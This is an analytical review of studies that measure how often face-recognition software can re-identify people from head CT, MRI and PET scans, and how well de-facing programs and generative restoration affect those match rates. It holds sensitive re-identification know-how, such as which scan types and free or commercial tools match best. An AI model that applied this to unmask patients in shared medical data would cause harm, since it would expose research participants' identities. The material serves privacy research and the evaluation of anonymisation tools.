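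The 2022 results for FLAIR and T1-weighted scans differed by two people, which is too few to be meaningful. Schwarz and colleagues did not give the Azure version in the 2025 abstract, so it is unclear whether the latest result comes from a newer model. It would be hard to tell from the score, because even a perfect score on 207 people would have a confidence interval starting at about 98 percent, which overlaps the interval for the latest result. The test is now too easy to distinguish good software from better software.

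The four experiments in the table come from one laboratory, used one scanner model and one way of taking photographs, and share many of the same people. The 157 participants include the original 84, and the 182 and 207 appear to be later stages of the same recruitment. The four failures that recur in the results could be the same four people, although the published counts do not identify them. The repeats are good evidence that the result is stable at the Mayo Clinic, but they do not show whether another hospital would get 98 percent with its own scanners and volunteers.

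In 2021, Schwarz and colleagues wanted to know what kind of person escapes recognition, but the four failures with unaltered scans were too few to show any pattern.

### Free software

Microsoft later restricted access to its service, so Prakaashana and colleagues tested what someone could do with free programs alone. Their study, published in January 2025, used FLAIR scans and iPad photographs of 182 participants in the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging. The gallery contained all 81 renderings of each scan, for a total of 14,742 pictures. A match counted as correct if the highest-scoring picture, or set of pictures, came from the right person's scan.

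They tried two families of methods. The older one, feature matching, uses no knowledge of faces. A program such as ORB, part of the free image-processing library OpenCV, finds small distinctive spots in a picture, such as corners and sharp changes in brightness. It describes the pattern around each spot in a short code, then counts how many codes two pictures have in common. This works well for two photographs of the same building, but on a face many of the spots come from eyebrows, eyelashes, moles and highlights, which a rendering either lacks or shows in the wrong place.

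ORB and a similar method produced no correct matches for any of the 182 people. Random guessing would give one correct match on average and none about 37 percent of the time, so these methods did no better than chance. Prakaashana and colleagues note that an earlier publication reported moderate success with feature matching, which they could not reproduce with these volunteers.

The newer methods compare embeddings from neural networks. The team tested two free packages, DeepFace and face_recognition, with their included networks, without retraining them on renderings. Used directly, the packages correctly identified 51 to 55 percent of the participants.

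Adding a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into groups, raised this to 58 or 59 percent, an improvement of roughly ten people out of 182. The method takes the 81 embeddings from each person's scan and looks for the boundary that separates them from everyone else's with the widest possible gap. It then matches the photograph to the person on whose side of the boundaries its embedding falls. One odd rendering that happens to resemble a stranger's photograph has less influence this way than when the software simply picks the nearest embedding.

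The 59 percent success rate corresponds to about 107 of the 182 people, with a confidence interval of roughly 52 to 66 percent. Prakaashana and colleagues conclude that someone with free software could re-identify a participant from a brain scan "most of the time". That is true for this gallery, where random matching would succeed half of one percent of the time, but it is a generous summary because two in five people were matched to the wrong scan.

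The full paper, published in *NeuroImage* the same year, also gives figures for two commercial products. According to Prakaashana and colleagues' summary of the work, the products correctly matched 92 and 98 percent of the 182 participants, again in photo-to-scan searches. The best free method got about 75 people wrong, one commercial product about 15, and the other about four.

This 39-point gap is better evidence that software matters than any comparison across the years, because the volunteers and the kind of scan stayed the same. In the earlier Azure tests, the researchers used ten renderings per scan and added up scores over five photographs. Small differences like these can move a match rate by several points, but they could hardly account for a gap of 39. A match rate for "face recognition" that doesn't name the program leaves out the factor that matters most in these small galleries.

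The free packages found more than half of the participants without any adaptation to medical images, which also weakens the reassuring idea that only a company's best product can do this. But their success rate was low enough to make gallery size a concern. A network that already mismatched 75 of 182 people is likely to make more errors when the gallery grows to several thousand.

### Newer tests and the table of results

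Most recent work has moved away from unaltered scans and photographs. *A face-off of MRI research sequences by their need for de-facing* (2023) extended the Mayo tests to other types of MRI, some of which gave match rates close to zero. Other groups have tested modern face-recognition networks on medical images without photographs.

*Development of a defacing algorithm* used the FaceNet512 network to compare one CT rendering with another, and left comparisons with photographs for future work. *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy*, from March 2026, used the ArcFace network. Its researchers had no photographs of the patients, so they paired each original scan with a de-faced version of itself and with the de-faced scans of other patients. This test can show whether de-facing hides the features the network uses, but not how often the network would match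 a scan to a photograph.

Hospital archives contain thousands of head scans, but researchers who want matching photographs usually have to invite the patients back and obtain their consent. The Mayo team could do this because its volunteers were already returning for regular visits. The difficulty of obtaining photographs may be why a single collection of about 200 people still supplies the best-known figures. In June 2026, *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans*, a study of adults with Down syndrome, still cited 98 percent as the top rate for matching photographs to MRI.

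The table lists the tests that compared unaltered CT and structural MRI scans with small sets of photographs. All were closed-set tests, meaning that every scanned person was also in the photo set, and only Picasa could return no match.

| Date | Scan | Software | Gallery size | Direction | Correct matches | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | CT | Google Picasa | 29, rising to 179 | Scan-to-photo | 27.5% (8 of 29) in every phase | Mazura and colleagues |
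| 2019 | MRI, FLAIR | Microsoft Azure | 84 | Photo-to-scan | 83% (70 of 84); top five 95% | Schwarz and colleagues |
| 2021 | MRI, FLAIR | Azure, recognition_02 | 157 | Photo-to-scan | 97% (153 of 157) | Schwarz and colleagues |
| 2022 | MRI, FLAIR | Azure | 182 | Photo-to-scan | 98% (178 of 182) | Schwarz |
| 2022 | MRI, T1-weighted | Azure | 182 | Photo-to-scan | 97% (176 of 182) | Schwarz |
| January 2025 | MRI, type not stated | Azure, version not stated | 207 | Photo-to-scan | 98% (203 of 207) | Schwarz and colleagues |
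| January 2025 | MRI, FLAIR | DeepFace and face_recognition (free) | 182 | Photo-to-scan | 51–59% | Prakaashana and colleagues |
| January 2025 | MRI, FLAIR | Feature matching in OpenCV (free) | 182 | Photo-to-scan | 0% | Prakaashana and colleagues |
| 2025 | MRI | Two commercial products | 182 | Photo-to-scan | 92% and 98% | Prakaashana and colleagues |

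## How scan type and image quality change the match rate

The 98 percent match rate comes from detailed 3D MRI scans. In 2022 the Mayo team ran the same kind of photo-to-scan search on faces reconstructed from CT and positron emission tomography (PET) scans, and the software matched far fewer of them. A year later the team tested other kinds of MRI, and with some of them the software recognised almost nobody.

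### CT and PET faces against photographs

A PET scanner maps where an injected radioactive tracer collects in the body. A little of the tracer reaches the skin and muscles, so the map includes a faint outline of the face. The Mayo volunteers had received three tracers. FDG resembles sugar and shows how much energy tissue is using. PiB binds to amyloid and flortaucipir binds to tau, two proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease.

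Schwarz gives the counts for each type of scan. The confidence intervals in the table follow from them by Wilson's formula.

| Scan | Correct matches | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT from older PET/CT machines | 131 of 167 | 78% | 72–84% |
| Older PET, FDG | 54 of 129 | 42% | 34–50% |
| Older PET, flortaucipir | 59 of 167 | 35% | 28–43% |
| Older PET, PiB | 54 of 167 | 32% | 26–40% |
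| Newer PET, FDG | 14 of 14 | 100% | 78–100% |
| Newer PET, flortaucipir | 18 of 19 | 95% | 75–99% |
| Newer PET, PiB | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64–95% |

CT did worse than MRI even though it shows the boundary between air and skin very clearly. These CT scans came from combined PET/CT machines, which take a CT mainly to correct the PET image for radiation absorbed inside the head. Such scans usually use a lower X-ray dose and record less detail than a diagnostic CT. Morton (2022), in *Faces revealed from brain PET images*, a news report on the study, also mentions image faults from dental work and from the nose bridges of face masks. A thin-slice diagnostic CT might well match more than 78 percent of the time.

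Later papers, such as *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans*, often quote a range of 78 to 83 percent for CT. The 2022 counts support only the 78 percent figure. The 83 percent figure equals the Mayo team's 2019 rate for MRI, so the range may mix CT and MRI results.

The researchers had not expected PET faces to be recognisable because, according to Morton, they assumed that a resolution of roughly 5 mm or worse would be too coarse. Many of the scans also left out the nose or mouth, so the team made "advanced" reconstructions that filled in the missing parts, as well as "standard" ones that showed only what the scanner had recorded. A filled-in nose carries no information about the person, but it may help the software detect a face. The head restraints caused little distortion in the brow ridge, which the software relies on most.

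The differences between the three tracers on the older machines are hard to interpret. FDG had the highest match rate but also the smallest gallery, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between FDG and PiB about one time in ten.

The newer machine, a Siemens Biograph Vision 600, made a much larger difference. The software recognised nearly all of the few volunteers who had PET scans on it at later visits. The older machines were GE models of the generation then most common in research collections, so their rates of 32 to 42 percent apply to the scans those collections held in 2022. The Siemens rates are a better guide to the scans studies are adding now.

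The samples are tiny, though, and gallery size could explain part of the gain if the software had only the 19 newer flortaucipir faces to choose from, instead of 167. If the scores for right and wrong faces follow bell curves of equal width, software that finds 35 percent of people in a gallery of 167 would find about two thirds in a gallery of 19, even with no better images. But it would match 18 or more of the 19 well under 1 percent of the time. So even with the smaller gallery, the newer scanner probably did produce more recognisable faces.

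### Which kinds of MRI show a face

An MRI machine can run many sequences, which are programs of radio pulses and magnetic-field changes that determine what the image shows and how sharp it is. The best comparison of them is *A face-off of MRI research sequences by their need for de-facing*, which used current research versions of the manufacturers' own sequences.

| Sequence | Typical use | Match rate |
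| --- | --- | --- |
| 3D T1-weighted, T2-weighted and T2-FLAIR | Detailed anatomy, damaged tissue | 96–98% |
| 2D T2-FLAIR | Damaged tissue | 44–45% |
| 3D multi-echo gradient echo | Iron deposits, small bleeds | 44–45% |
| T2* image derived from the multi-echo scan | Iron deposits, small bleeds | 10% |
| Diffusion, functional and arterial spin labelling | Nerve fibres, brain activity, blood flow | 0–8% |

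The two FLAIR results are the clearest comparison because both sequences bring out the same tissue features. The match rate with 2D FLAIR was less than half the rate with 3D FLAIR. A 3D sequence collects data from the whole head at once and can produce small voxels of similar size in every direction. A 2D sequence collects one slice at a time, and the slices are usually several millimetres thick, so the rendered face has visible steps.

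Thick slices can't fully explain the difference, since the multi-echo scan was also 3D and did no better than 2D FLAIR. Processing also matters, because the T2* image came from the same multi-echo data, but the software matched only a tenth of the faces made from it. Two files from one scanning session can therefore differ greatly in how easily someone could identify the person.

The sequences at the bottom of the table use echo-planar and spiral imaging, which capture a slice in a fraction of a second to follow brain activity or avoid blur from movement. The voxels are usually large, and the image warps or loses signal where tissue meets air, such as around the nose and sinuses. These sequences also commonly suppress the signal from fat, including the fat under the skin, which leaves less of the face to render.

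Even 8 percent is above chance, since it would mean about 15 correct matches in a gallery of 182, where guessing would give one. The 2023 study nevertheless concluded that the risk was low enough to share diffusion, functional and arterial spin labelling scans with the face intact. It recommended reassessing the risk if a sequence left out fat suppression, covered the full face or had less distortion.

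The advice on arterial spin labelling was out of date within about a year. This technique measures blood flow by using radio pulses to tag blood before it enters the brain. Schwarz, Choe and colleagues (2024) report in *Implementation and validation of face de-identification (de-facing) in ADNI4* that the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which has shared more than 120,000 images of over 2,800 people, had planned to leave the faces in its blood-flow scans. The team then found that faces were much more identifiable in new sequences from Siemens and Philips than in those companies' earlier sequences or GE's existing one. ADNI decided to withhold all blood-flow scans from the current phase of the study until it had a tested way to remove the faces.

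A very sharp scan does not pose this problem if the face lies outside the imaged region. For this reason, according to the same paper, ADNI releases its high-resolution scans of the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, without altering them.

The low match rates for fast sequences give participants in brain studies limited protection. A research session usually includes several sequences, nearly always including a 3D T1-weighted scan, and someone trying to identify a participant will use whichever file gives the best face. The low rates for functional scans protect participants only if the study shares those scans alone or has removed the face from the sharper ones.

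Hospitals still take many routine MRI scans in 2D. For these scans, a match rate closer to 45 percent than 98 percent would be a more sensible starting estimate, at least with a small gallery and good photographs.

### Slice thickness and what a self-match measures

Researchers without photographs of their patients have compared scans with other scans, which lets them change one feature of the image at a time. These tests measure whether an image keeps enough facial detail for software to tell people apart. They do not include the harder step of matching a grey, hairless rendering to a photograph.

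*Reproducibility of Facial Information in Three-Dimensional Reconstructed Head Images* used this approach to study slice thickness in CT. The researchers used scans of 60 patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital, each covering the entire face in 1 mm slices, and computed nine coarser versions of each scan, with slices from 2 to 10 mm thick. A face that measures 180 mm from hairline to chin has 180 slices at 1 mm but only 18 at 10 mm, so about one slice covers the opening of an eye.

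The gallery contained seven views of each patient's 1 mm face, and the probes were front views of the coarser faces. The researchers ran the test with three commercial programs, from Microsoft, Amazon and NEC. The table gives the counts for Microsoft's program. The last column shows matches as a share of the faces the program detected.

| Slice thickness | Faces detected | Correct matches | Match rate, all 60 | Match rate, detected faces |
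| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 mm | 60 | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 mm | 59 | 59 | 98.3% | 100% |
| 4 mm | 59 | 59 | 98.3% | 100% |
| 5 mm | 57 | 57 | 95.0% | 100% |
| 6 mm | 55 | 51 | 85.0% | 93% |
| 7 mm | 52 | 43 | 71.7% | 83% |
| 8 mm | 47 | 32 | 53.3% | 68% |
| 9 mm | 41 | 17 | 28.3% | 41% |
| 10 mm | 37 | 10 | 16.7% | 27% |

Up to 5 mm, the program apparently matched every face it detected, so it failed only when it detected no face in the picture. Marking the face by hand or trying another detector could prevent some of those failures. From 6 mm upwards, the program also began to confuse patients with one another, and by 10 mm it matched most of the faces it detected to the wrong person.

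Each extra millimetre of slice thickness reduced the odds of a match by about 59 percent for Microsoft's program, 69 percent for Amazon's and 48 percent for NEC's. The median thickest slice that still gave a match was 8 mm, 7 mm and 6.5 mm respectively, so no single thickness makes a scan safe from every program.

The researchers note that hospitals usually take head CTs with slices of 3 to 5 mm, and Microsoft's program still had a match rate of at least 95 percent at those thicknesses. That rate doesn't measure how often such a scan would match a photograph, because both faces in each correct pair were rendered from the same scan. The researchers acknowledge that comparing renderings with each other may have inflated the match rate.

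A low match rate between scans is more informative than a high one. If a program can't match a face from a 10 mm scan to a sharper version of the same face, it is unlikely to match that face to a photograph. The scan-to-scan rate is therefore a rough upper limit on the photograph rate for the same program and a gallery of the same size. At 2 mm the scan-to-scan rate is 100 percent, so it doesn't narrow the range of possible photograph rates.

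The study also suggests that scans with slices of 8 mm or more may not need anonymising in many cases, because their match rate falls below 60 percent. This 60 percent cut-off is weakly supported. It comes from the earlier experiments with human viewers, which the study summarises as identification rates of 40 to 61 percent. Neither figure is the share of faces identified, and neither marks a level below which identifying someone becomes difficult. If the program matched 53 percent of 8 mm faces to photographs, few hospitals would consider those scans anonymous.

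The thick slices were also artificial, and every face in the study was complete. A real 5 mm scan may have been tilted or may stop above the mouth. The researchers say the effect of partial coverage still needs investigating. Partial coverage could matter more than slice thickness for ordinary brain CTs, which often leave out part of the face.

### Matching one scan to another

Comparing two different scans of a person is a harder and more realistic test than comparing two versions of the same scan. *Exploring de-anonymization risks in PET imaging* (2024) used PET/CT scans of 853 patients from AutoPET, a restricted collection. The study removed noise from the PET and CT images, converted them to 2D, and measured how often a patient's PET image could be matched to the right CT image without any other information. With one image per patient, a random guess would be right 1 time in 853.

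This gallery was more than four times as large as any in the Mayo tests. However, matching PET to CT has two advantages that matching a scan to a photograph lacks. A PET/CT machine takes both images in one session, with the patient lying in the same position, and it normally uses the CT to correct the PET image, so the two are not fully independent.

Removing the whole face from a CT scan can remove tissue that cancer researchers want to examine, because a head and neck tumour may lie close to the face. For *Development of a defacing algorithm*, researchers at McGill University in Montreal found 70 radiotherapy patients who had two planning CTs, typically taken a week or more apart because the treatment plan needed revising. They rendered a white, front-facing head from each scan and compared the embeddings using FaceNet512, a free network. The program matched 68 of the 70 same-patient pairs,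 or 97 percent.

The figure and the Mayo team's similar rate for MRI and photographs measure different things. The Mayo software had to rank the right person above everyone else. FaceNet512 only had to find two faces similar enough to pass a threshold, and faces of different patients could pass too. When the researchers compared every patient with every other patient, the program accepted 258 of the 2,415 pairs, or 11 percent.

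An 11 percent error rate per pair produces many false matches in a search. Someone looking for one of these patients among all 70 would usually get the right scan, along with scans of about seven strangers (0.107 × 69 ≈ 7.4). In a collection of 10,000 patients, the search would return scans of over 1,000 strangers. The right scan might still have the best score, but the 97 percent figure does not measure how often that happens.

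The researchers' choice of threshold produced this balance. They chose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is the rate of correct matches minus the false-positive rate. Here it was 97.1 minus 10.7, or about 86 percentage points. The index gives a one-point rise in the false-positive rate the same weight as a one-point fall in the rate of correct matches. That is reasonable for checking whether a network can tell patients apart, which the researchers wanted to know before testing their face-removal method. A search compares each probe with thousands of wrong faces and only one right one, so a sensible threshold would be much stricter and would miss more of the right people.

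In radiotherapy scans, patients treated for head and neck cancer usually wear an immobilization mask, a sheet of plastic mesh moulded to the face to keep the head in the same position at every session. The mask presses on the nose and brow, and it lies so close to the skin that, depending on the cut-off, a rendering may show the plastic instead of the face.

A mask could raise or lower the scores in a scan-to-scan test. Two scans of a patient in the same mask would share its shape, which would make them easier to match for a reason that has little to do with the face. But mesh over the eyes and mouth could also make different patients look more alike and produce more false matches. The mask could only make a scan harder to match to a photograph, because people don't wear these masks in ordinary photographs. A high match rate between masked CTs is therefore especially poor evidence that software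 could find the patient on the web.

*Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice* tested scan-to-scan matching without a face rendering, using one MRI slice from each of 112 people to search for them among 5,770 identities. The right identity ranked first in 107 cases, or 96 percent, and combining slices from four regions of the head raised this to 110. One of the two remaining failures was an adolescent scanned at ages 10 and 17, whose correct identity ranked no better than 137th.

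That gallery was about 28 times as large as the Mayo team's largest, which held 207 people, yet the match rate was almost the same. The region around the maxillary sinuses, the air spaces behind the cheeks, worked best. An ordinary photograph doesn't show these sinuses, so the method works only for someone who already has a scan labeled with the person's name, as a hospital might.

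## Match rates after the face has been removed from the scan

Before sharing a head scan, many research groups run a program that removes or disguises the face, a step called de-facing. De-facing lowers the match rate far below the 98 percent measured with unaltered scans, but seldom to the level of guessing. The remaining match rate depends on the program and on how much effort someone puts into using the facial information left in the scan.

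### Cutting, blurring and replacing

Most de-facing programs start by lining the scan up with a template, a standard head on which the developers have marked the face. The program then changes the voxels in the marked region. Three popular free programs, mri_deface, pydeface and fsl_deface, set those voxels to zero, which leaves empty air in place of that part of the face. Quickshear, another free program, finds the brain and makes a single flat cut in front of it.

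Other programs blur the outer contour of the face. *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* describes an experiment on MRI scans of 581 people that used a neural network to show that blurring may not stop a determined person. Theyers and colleagues left blurring programs out of their comparison for this reason.

A program can also replace the face. The Mayo team's mri_reface inserts an average face made from the scans of 177 people. MiDeFace, a newer program in the brain-analysis package FreeSurfer, fills a layer around the true surface of the face with random noise. The most drastic option is skull stripping, which deletes everything except the brain.

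The brow ridge, the part of the face that recognition software relies on most, is also the hardest to remove safely. Clunie and colleagues report that it lies within a few millimetres of the frontal lobe. A slightly too deep cut therefore removes brain tissue from the scan, while a cautious cut leaves the ridge in place. The defacing tool mri_deface never deletes a voxel within 7 mm of what it classifies as brain, which probably leaves much of the ridge intact. Human viewers seem to use the ridge too. Five of the nine raters in Theyers and colleagues' test said they relied on the eyebrows after the face was removed. They presumably meant the bone, since the renderings have no eyebrow hair.

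### The 10 percent and 38 percent figures

In 2021 Schwarz and colleagues repeated their photo-to-scan test on 157 volunteers after de-facing the scans with four programs. Guessing would correctly match about one of them, or 0.6 percent.

| De-facing program | Faces detected | Correct matches | Correct matches with the gaps filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 157 | 153 (97%) | – |
| mri_deface | 18 | 16 (10%) | 52 (33%) |
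| pydeface | 20 | 16 (10%) | 59 (38%) |
| fsl_deface | 5 | 5 (3%) | 44 (28%) |
| mri_reface | 157 | 47 (30%) | – |

The three programs that cut the face away usually left so little that Microsoft's Azure software found no face. When it did find one, it made the right match in 37 of 43 cases (86 percent). The 10 and 3 percent match rates therefore mostly reflect how often the programs left too much of the face. In a scan from another collection, mri_deface cut into the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and left the face intact.

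The researchers tested whether the program had removed the identifying information from the other scans or only stopped the software from detecting a face. They filled the gaps with the corresponding parts of an average face. Azure then detected a face almost every time, and the match rates rose to 33, 38 and 28 percent.

Everyone got the same average face, fitted to their head, so the extra matches must have come from what the defacing program had left, such as the eyes, the forehead or the proportions of the head. Schwarz and colleagues noticed that mri_deface and pydeface often left the eyes, while fsl_deface reliably removed them, and think this is why fsl_deface protected people better. But leftover eyes can't be the main explanation, because the difference was only 8 to 15 people and Azure still matched 44 people whose eyes were gone.

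The lower figures estimate the success of someone who renders the shared file as it is, and the higher ones that of someone with considerable skill in image processing. Both come from the same favourable closed-set conditions as the rates for unaltered scans. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* uses match rates of this kind as the starting point for simulating larger populations.

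Some people were easy to match whichever de-facing program was used. Azure matched eight of the 157 after all four kinds of de-facing, counting the filled-in versions. If each program had left a random set of people recognisable, fewer than two would have been in all four sets. Azure also matched men more often than women, and people with large heads more often than those with small ones. The researchers could not tell whether the de-facing programs or the recognition software caused these differences, since almost everyone had matched before de-facing.

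### How often removal fails

Theyers and colleagues ran six de-facing programs on 300 MRI scans of people aged 3 to 85. A scan passed if it had lost no brain tissue and its rendering showed no more than one partial facial feature. The pass rate was highest for afni_refacer (89 percent), compared with 83 percent for pydeface and 39 percent for Quickshear, which often left the eyes and sometimes the mouth. For most of the programs, nearly all failures came from leftover facial features rather than lost brain tissue.

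Failure rates varied with the age of the person scanned. Pydeface passed only 64 percent of the time in the oldest group, aged 44 to 85, while afni_refacer did worst with children and young adults. A research group that tests a program on young volunteers could easily overestimate how well it will work in a dementia study.

Quickshear did much better in *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy*, which tested four programs on cancer patients' scans by matching the originals to de-faced versions. Its measure is the probability that a correct pair scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect matching. The ranges cover different kinds of scan.

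| Program | Method | Probability that the correct pair scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quickshear | One flat cut | 0.61–0.74 |
| Carina's deidentifier (commercial) | Blurred mask | 0.59–0.80 |
| mri_reface | Average face | 0.70–0.91 |
| biometric_mask | Partial removal | 0.76–0.94 |

Quickshear probably did better in the cancer study because the researchers adjusted the cut by hand when it left part of the face, whereas Theyers and colleagues used the default setting. They also excluded scans on which a program had plainly failed. These probabilities may overstate the chance of matching a scan to a photograph, because each correct pair shares every part of the head that the program did not touch.

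Research groups usually check de-faced scans by eye. In *A generalisable head MRI defacing pipeline*, Garcia-Foncillas Macias, Kujawa and colleagues (2025) reported that 2,564 of 2,566 scans of patients with meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining, passed such a check. That rate is far better than the one Theyers and colleagues found, but the patients were different and one engineer did the checking. The result shows that the eyes, nose and mouth can be completely removed on a large scale, but it doesn't give a match rate. The 2021 results for fsl_deface are a reason for caution, because Azure could match more than a quarter of those people after the gaps were filled.

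Automatic face detection is not a good substitute for a match rate. In *Deep learning-based defacing tool for CT angiography*, a detector found a face in 42 of 50 unaltered CT scans and still found one in 31 after de-facing. Some of those 31 detections may be false, because Theyers and colleagues found that detectors can mistake eye sockets and large blood vessels for a face.

### The rates published in 2025

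In January 2025, Schwarz and colleagues reported a test of newer de-facing software on 207 volunteers. Azure matched 203 of them when the scans were unaltered, 24 (11.6 percent) after MiDeFace, and 17 (8.2 percent) after mri_reface. Guessing would match one person (0.5 percent).

Schwarz and colleagues conclude that mri_reface protects identity better than MiDeFace. In tests on the same volunteers, 17 people were matched after mri_reface and 24 after MiDeFace. This difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if at least 16 of the 17 were also among the 24. Visual ratings support the conclusion more strongly. mri_reface altered the whole face and spared the whole brain much more often, although most of MiDeFace's failures were subtle and affected less recognisable parts of the face.

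The 8 percent match rate for mri_reface is a large improvement on the 30 percent of 2021. By 2023, according to Clunie and colleagues, the program also replaced the teeth and gave the new face the same noise as the rest of the scan. Changes like these probably account for most of the drop, since Azure is unlikely to have become worse at recognising faces. Clunie and colleagues also report that de-facing with mri_reface cut the match rate from 78 to 5 percent for CT, and from 32–41 percent to 0–3.5 percent for PET.

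If 8 percent of the 207 volunteers, or about 17 people, are still matched, some of those matches may reflect sex and age rather than a recognisable face. Suppose the volunteers were spread evenly over both sexes and six decades of age, making 12 groups of about 17 people. Software that could recognise only the right group would pick at random within it and be right about once per group, or 12 times in all. This is a generous estimate, because a scan whose face has been replaced with an average one may not reveal much about age. The 44 to 59 matches in the 2021 test are too many to explain this way.

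These rates all come from the Mayo team, which also develops mri_reface. The few tests by other groups mostly found lower rates, but they used weaker software or included very few people. In a small test by Mikulan and colleagues, software recognised 30 to 50 percent of people from unaltered MRI scans, depending on the threshold, and at most one person after de-facing. Clunie and colleagues describe preliminary work in which four de-facing programs, including mri_reface, reduced the match rate to zero when tested with an open-source recognition package.

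Steeg and colleagues used mri_deface to remove the faces from the scans of the two people they had identified through a web search, and the search no longer found them. Pernet and colleagues cite this as demonstrating that de-facing is effective, but a result from two people is weak evidence. If mri_deface left 10 percent of people recognisable, the search would still miss both people 81 percent of the time, and at 33 percent it would miss both 45 percent of the time.

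### Can generative models bring the face back?

The image generators that fill in missing parts of photographs can also fill in missing parts of a scan. The resulting face can look real and still not identify the person. The model infers the missing features from the parts that remain, so it can recover only what those parts predict. The width of the forehead helps predict the width of the face, but perhaps not the tip of the nose to any great extent.

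Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that restoration recovers some of a person's true facial shape, in *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI*. They trained a generative model on scans of 180 people and tested it on 484 others, 469 of them from a different collection. For each person, they measured the average distance between the surfaces of the restored and true faces. After defacing with mri_deface, pydeface, fsl_deface or Quickshear, the restored faces were significantly closer to the true faces than an average face was. When the model had only the brain to work from, its faces were further from the true faces than the average face was.

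A restored face can be a millimetre closer to its owner's face than the average face is and still resemble hundreds of other people just as well, so surface distance can't be read as a match rate. The result suggests that match rates for these programs could exceed the 28 to 38 percent found in 2021, because those tests replaced the missing face with an average one and Gao and colleagues' model produced something closer to the original. How much higher the rate would go is unknown until someone compares the restored faces with photographs.

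Replacing the face seems to protect against re-identification better than deleting it. *Red Teaming mri_reface* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gao's group and Schwarz tried to restore the faces in 469 scans that mri_reface had altered. Their best attempt produced realistic faces that were no closer to the real people's faces than a population average was. They tested three approaches, so another might still succeed, but this was a more serious test than a developer's own check because one author developed the program and another had led the earlier work against de-facing.

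A 2026 experiment with portraits gave much higher match rates, but they do not apply to scans. *How much of a face is a face* covered parts of 10,000 computer-generated portraits, had a model restore them, and used software to check each result against the original. The software accepted 98.9 percent when only the eyes had been covered and 33.9 percent when the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth had all been covered. Each restored picture still had the original's pixels in the uncovered areas, whereas a de-faced scan shares no pixels with a photograph. The software also only had to match each picture to its original, not pick one person out of many.

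### What de-facing costs

De-facing can alter brain measurements even when it leaves every brain voxel untouched. Clunie and colleagues give two reasons. Analysis programs align each head with a template, and the nose affects the alignment of the whole head. The programs also identify grey matter partly by comparing brightness across the entire image, so changing the face affects the comparison.

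In 300 scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, Schwarz and colleagues found that de-facing generally changed brain measurements less than scanning the same person twice in a row did. The effect was larger in a few regions. With one analysis program, the pallidum, a structure deep in the brain, measured 6 to 11 percent larger on average after de-facing. For comparison, the hippocampus of a person with Alzheimer's disease shrinks by 2 to 4 percent a year. A 6 to 11 percent shift could distort the results of a study that pools de-faced scans with unaltered ones, though it would matter less if every scan had been de-faced with the same program.

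Average faces may also fit some people badly. In *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans of adults*, Russell, Rafii and colleagues (2026) tested mri_reface on people with Down syndrome, whose faces and skulls differ in shape from those in the template. In 37 adults, they found no significant effect on brain measurements after correcting for multiple comparisons. The program had altered some brain tissue in the scans of two others, whom the researchers excluded, but a small change to one setting fixed the problem.

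Removing the face also removes information that researchers might have used. Gao and colleagues used head MRI to predict the density of muscles elsewhere in the body, as measured by CT. Their predictions were significantly worse with de-faced scans, and predictions for the shin muscles worked only with the original scans. Other projects need the face to place electrodes or calculate radiation doses.

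For some cancers, de-facing would destroy the data researchers want to share. Even the program from *Development of a defacing algorithm to protect the privacy*, designed for head and neck cancer, removed part of the area to be treated with radiation in 4.9 percent of patients, mainly those with tumours in the nasal cavity or sinuses. General-purpose programs do far more damage. In the head and neck scans of the radiotherapy study, Quickshear changed the volume of the mouth cavity by 51 percent on average and that of the lower jaw by 40 percent. The same study cites an earlier trial of eight programs on MRI scans of 55 head and neck patients, in which five produced no usable images.

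Clunie and colleagues mention a possible compromise of removing the brow ridge and keeping more of the nose or mouth when a tumour is there. One of the workshop's presenters expected this to raise the risk of re-identification only mildly, but planned to measure it first.

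## Searches of large photograph collections

Every test against photographs described so far used a gallery of 207 people or fewer. Someone trying to identify an unnamed scan would have to search far more faces. Two groups have tried larger searches. FBI researchers searched for CT faces in galleries that reached at least 100,000 photographs, and a German hospital group submitted MRI faces to a public search engine that covers over 800 million images.

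### CT faces among more than 100,000 photographs

Biometric Update's *FBI researchers match CT scan data with patient photos* describes a 2017 study by Connie Parks and Keith Monson of the FBI's counterterrorism and forensic science research unit. The study used the CT faces of 128 men and women aged 18 to 60, who described their own ancestry as African, European or Hispanic. The scans came from two protocols, or sets of instructions for how the CT machine records the head. Face-recognition software compared each CT face with five photograph galleries of different sizes.

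The results vary enormously with the gallery and the protocol. The last column gives the chance rate for a gallery of 100,000.

| Position of the correct photograph | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Chance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6% | 61% | 0.001% |
| Among the first 50 | 31% | 91% | 0.05% |

Small samples can't explain a spread this wide. If each rate covers all 128 people, 6 percent is about eight of them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 12 percent, and the interval for 61 percent is 52 to 69 percent.

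Biometric Update gives only the two ends of each range, not a rate for each gallery. It also reports "the same accuracy range" for blind searches of more than 100,000 images, meaning searches that do not first narrow the gallery by sex or ancestry. This range more likely covers all five galleries than the largest alone, because the article attributes it to both the scanning protocol and the gallery size. The 61 percent then probably comes from a small gallery and the better protocol, and the 6 percent from a large gallery and the worse protocol, so 61 percent is not a reliable success rate for a search of 100,000 photographs.

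A rough calculation suggests that gallery size could account for much of the drop, though its exact share can't be worked out from the end points alone. If scores for right and wrong faces follow bell curves of equal width, software that ranks the right photograph first for 61 percent of people in a gallery of 1,000 would do so for about 38 percent in a gallery of 10,000 and 21 percent in a gallery of 100,000, using the same scans. On these assumptions, a hundredfold increase in gallery size would cause most of the fall from 61 to 6 percent, and worse scans would have to cause the rest. The true split depends on the size of the smallest gallery and on how closely real scores follow the curves.

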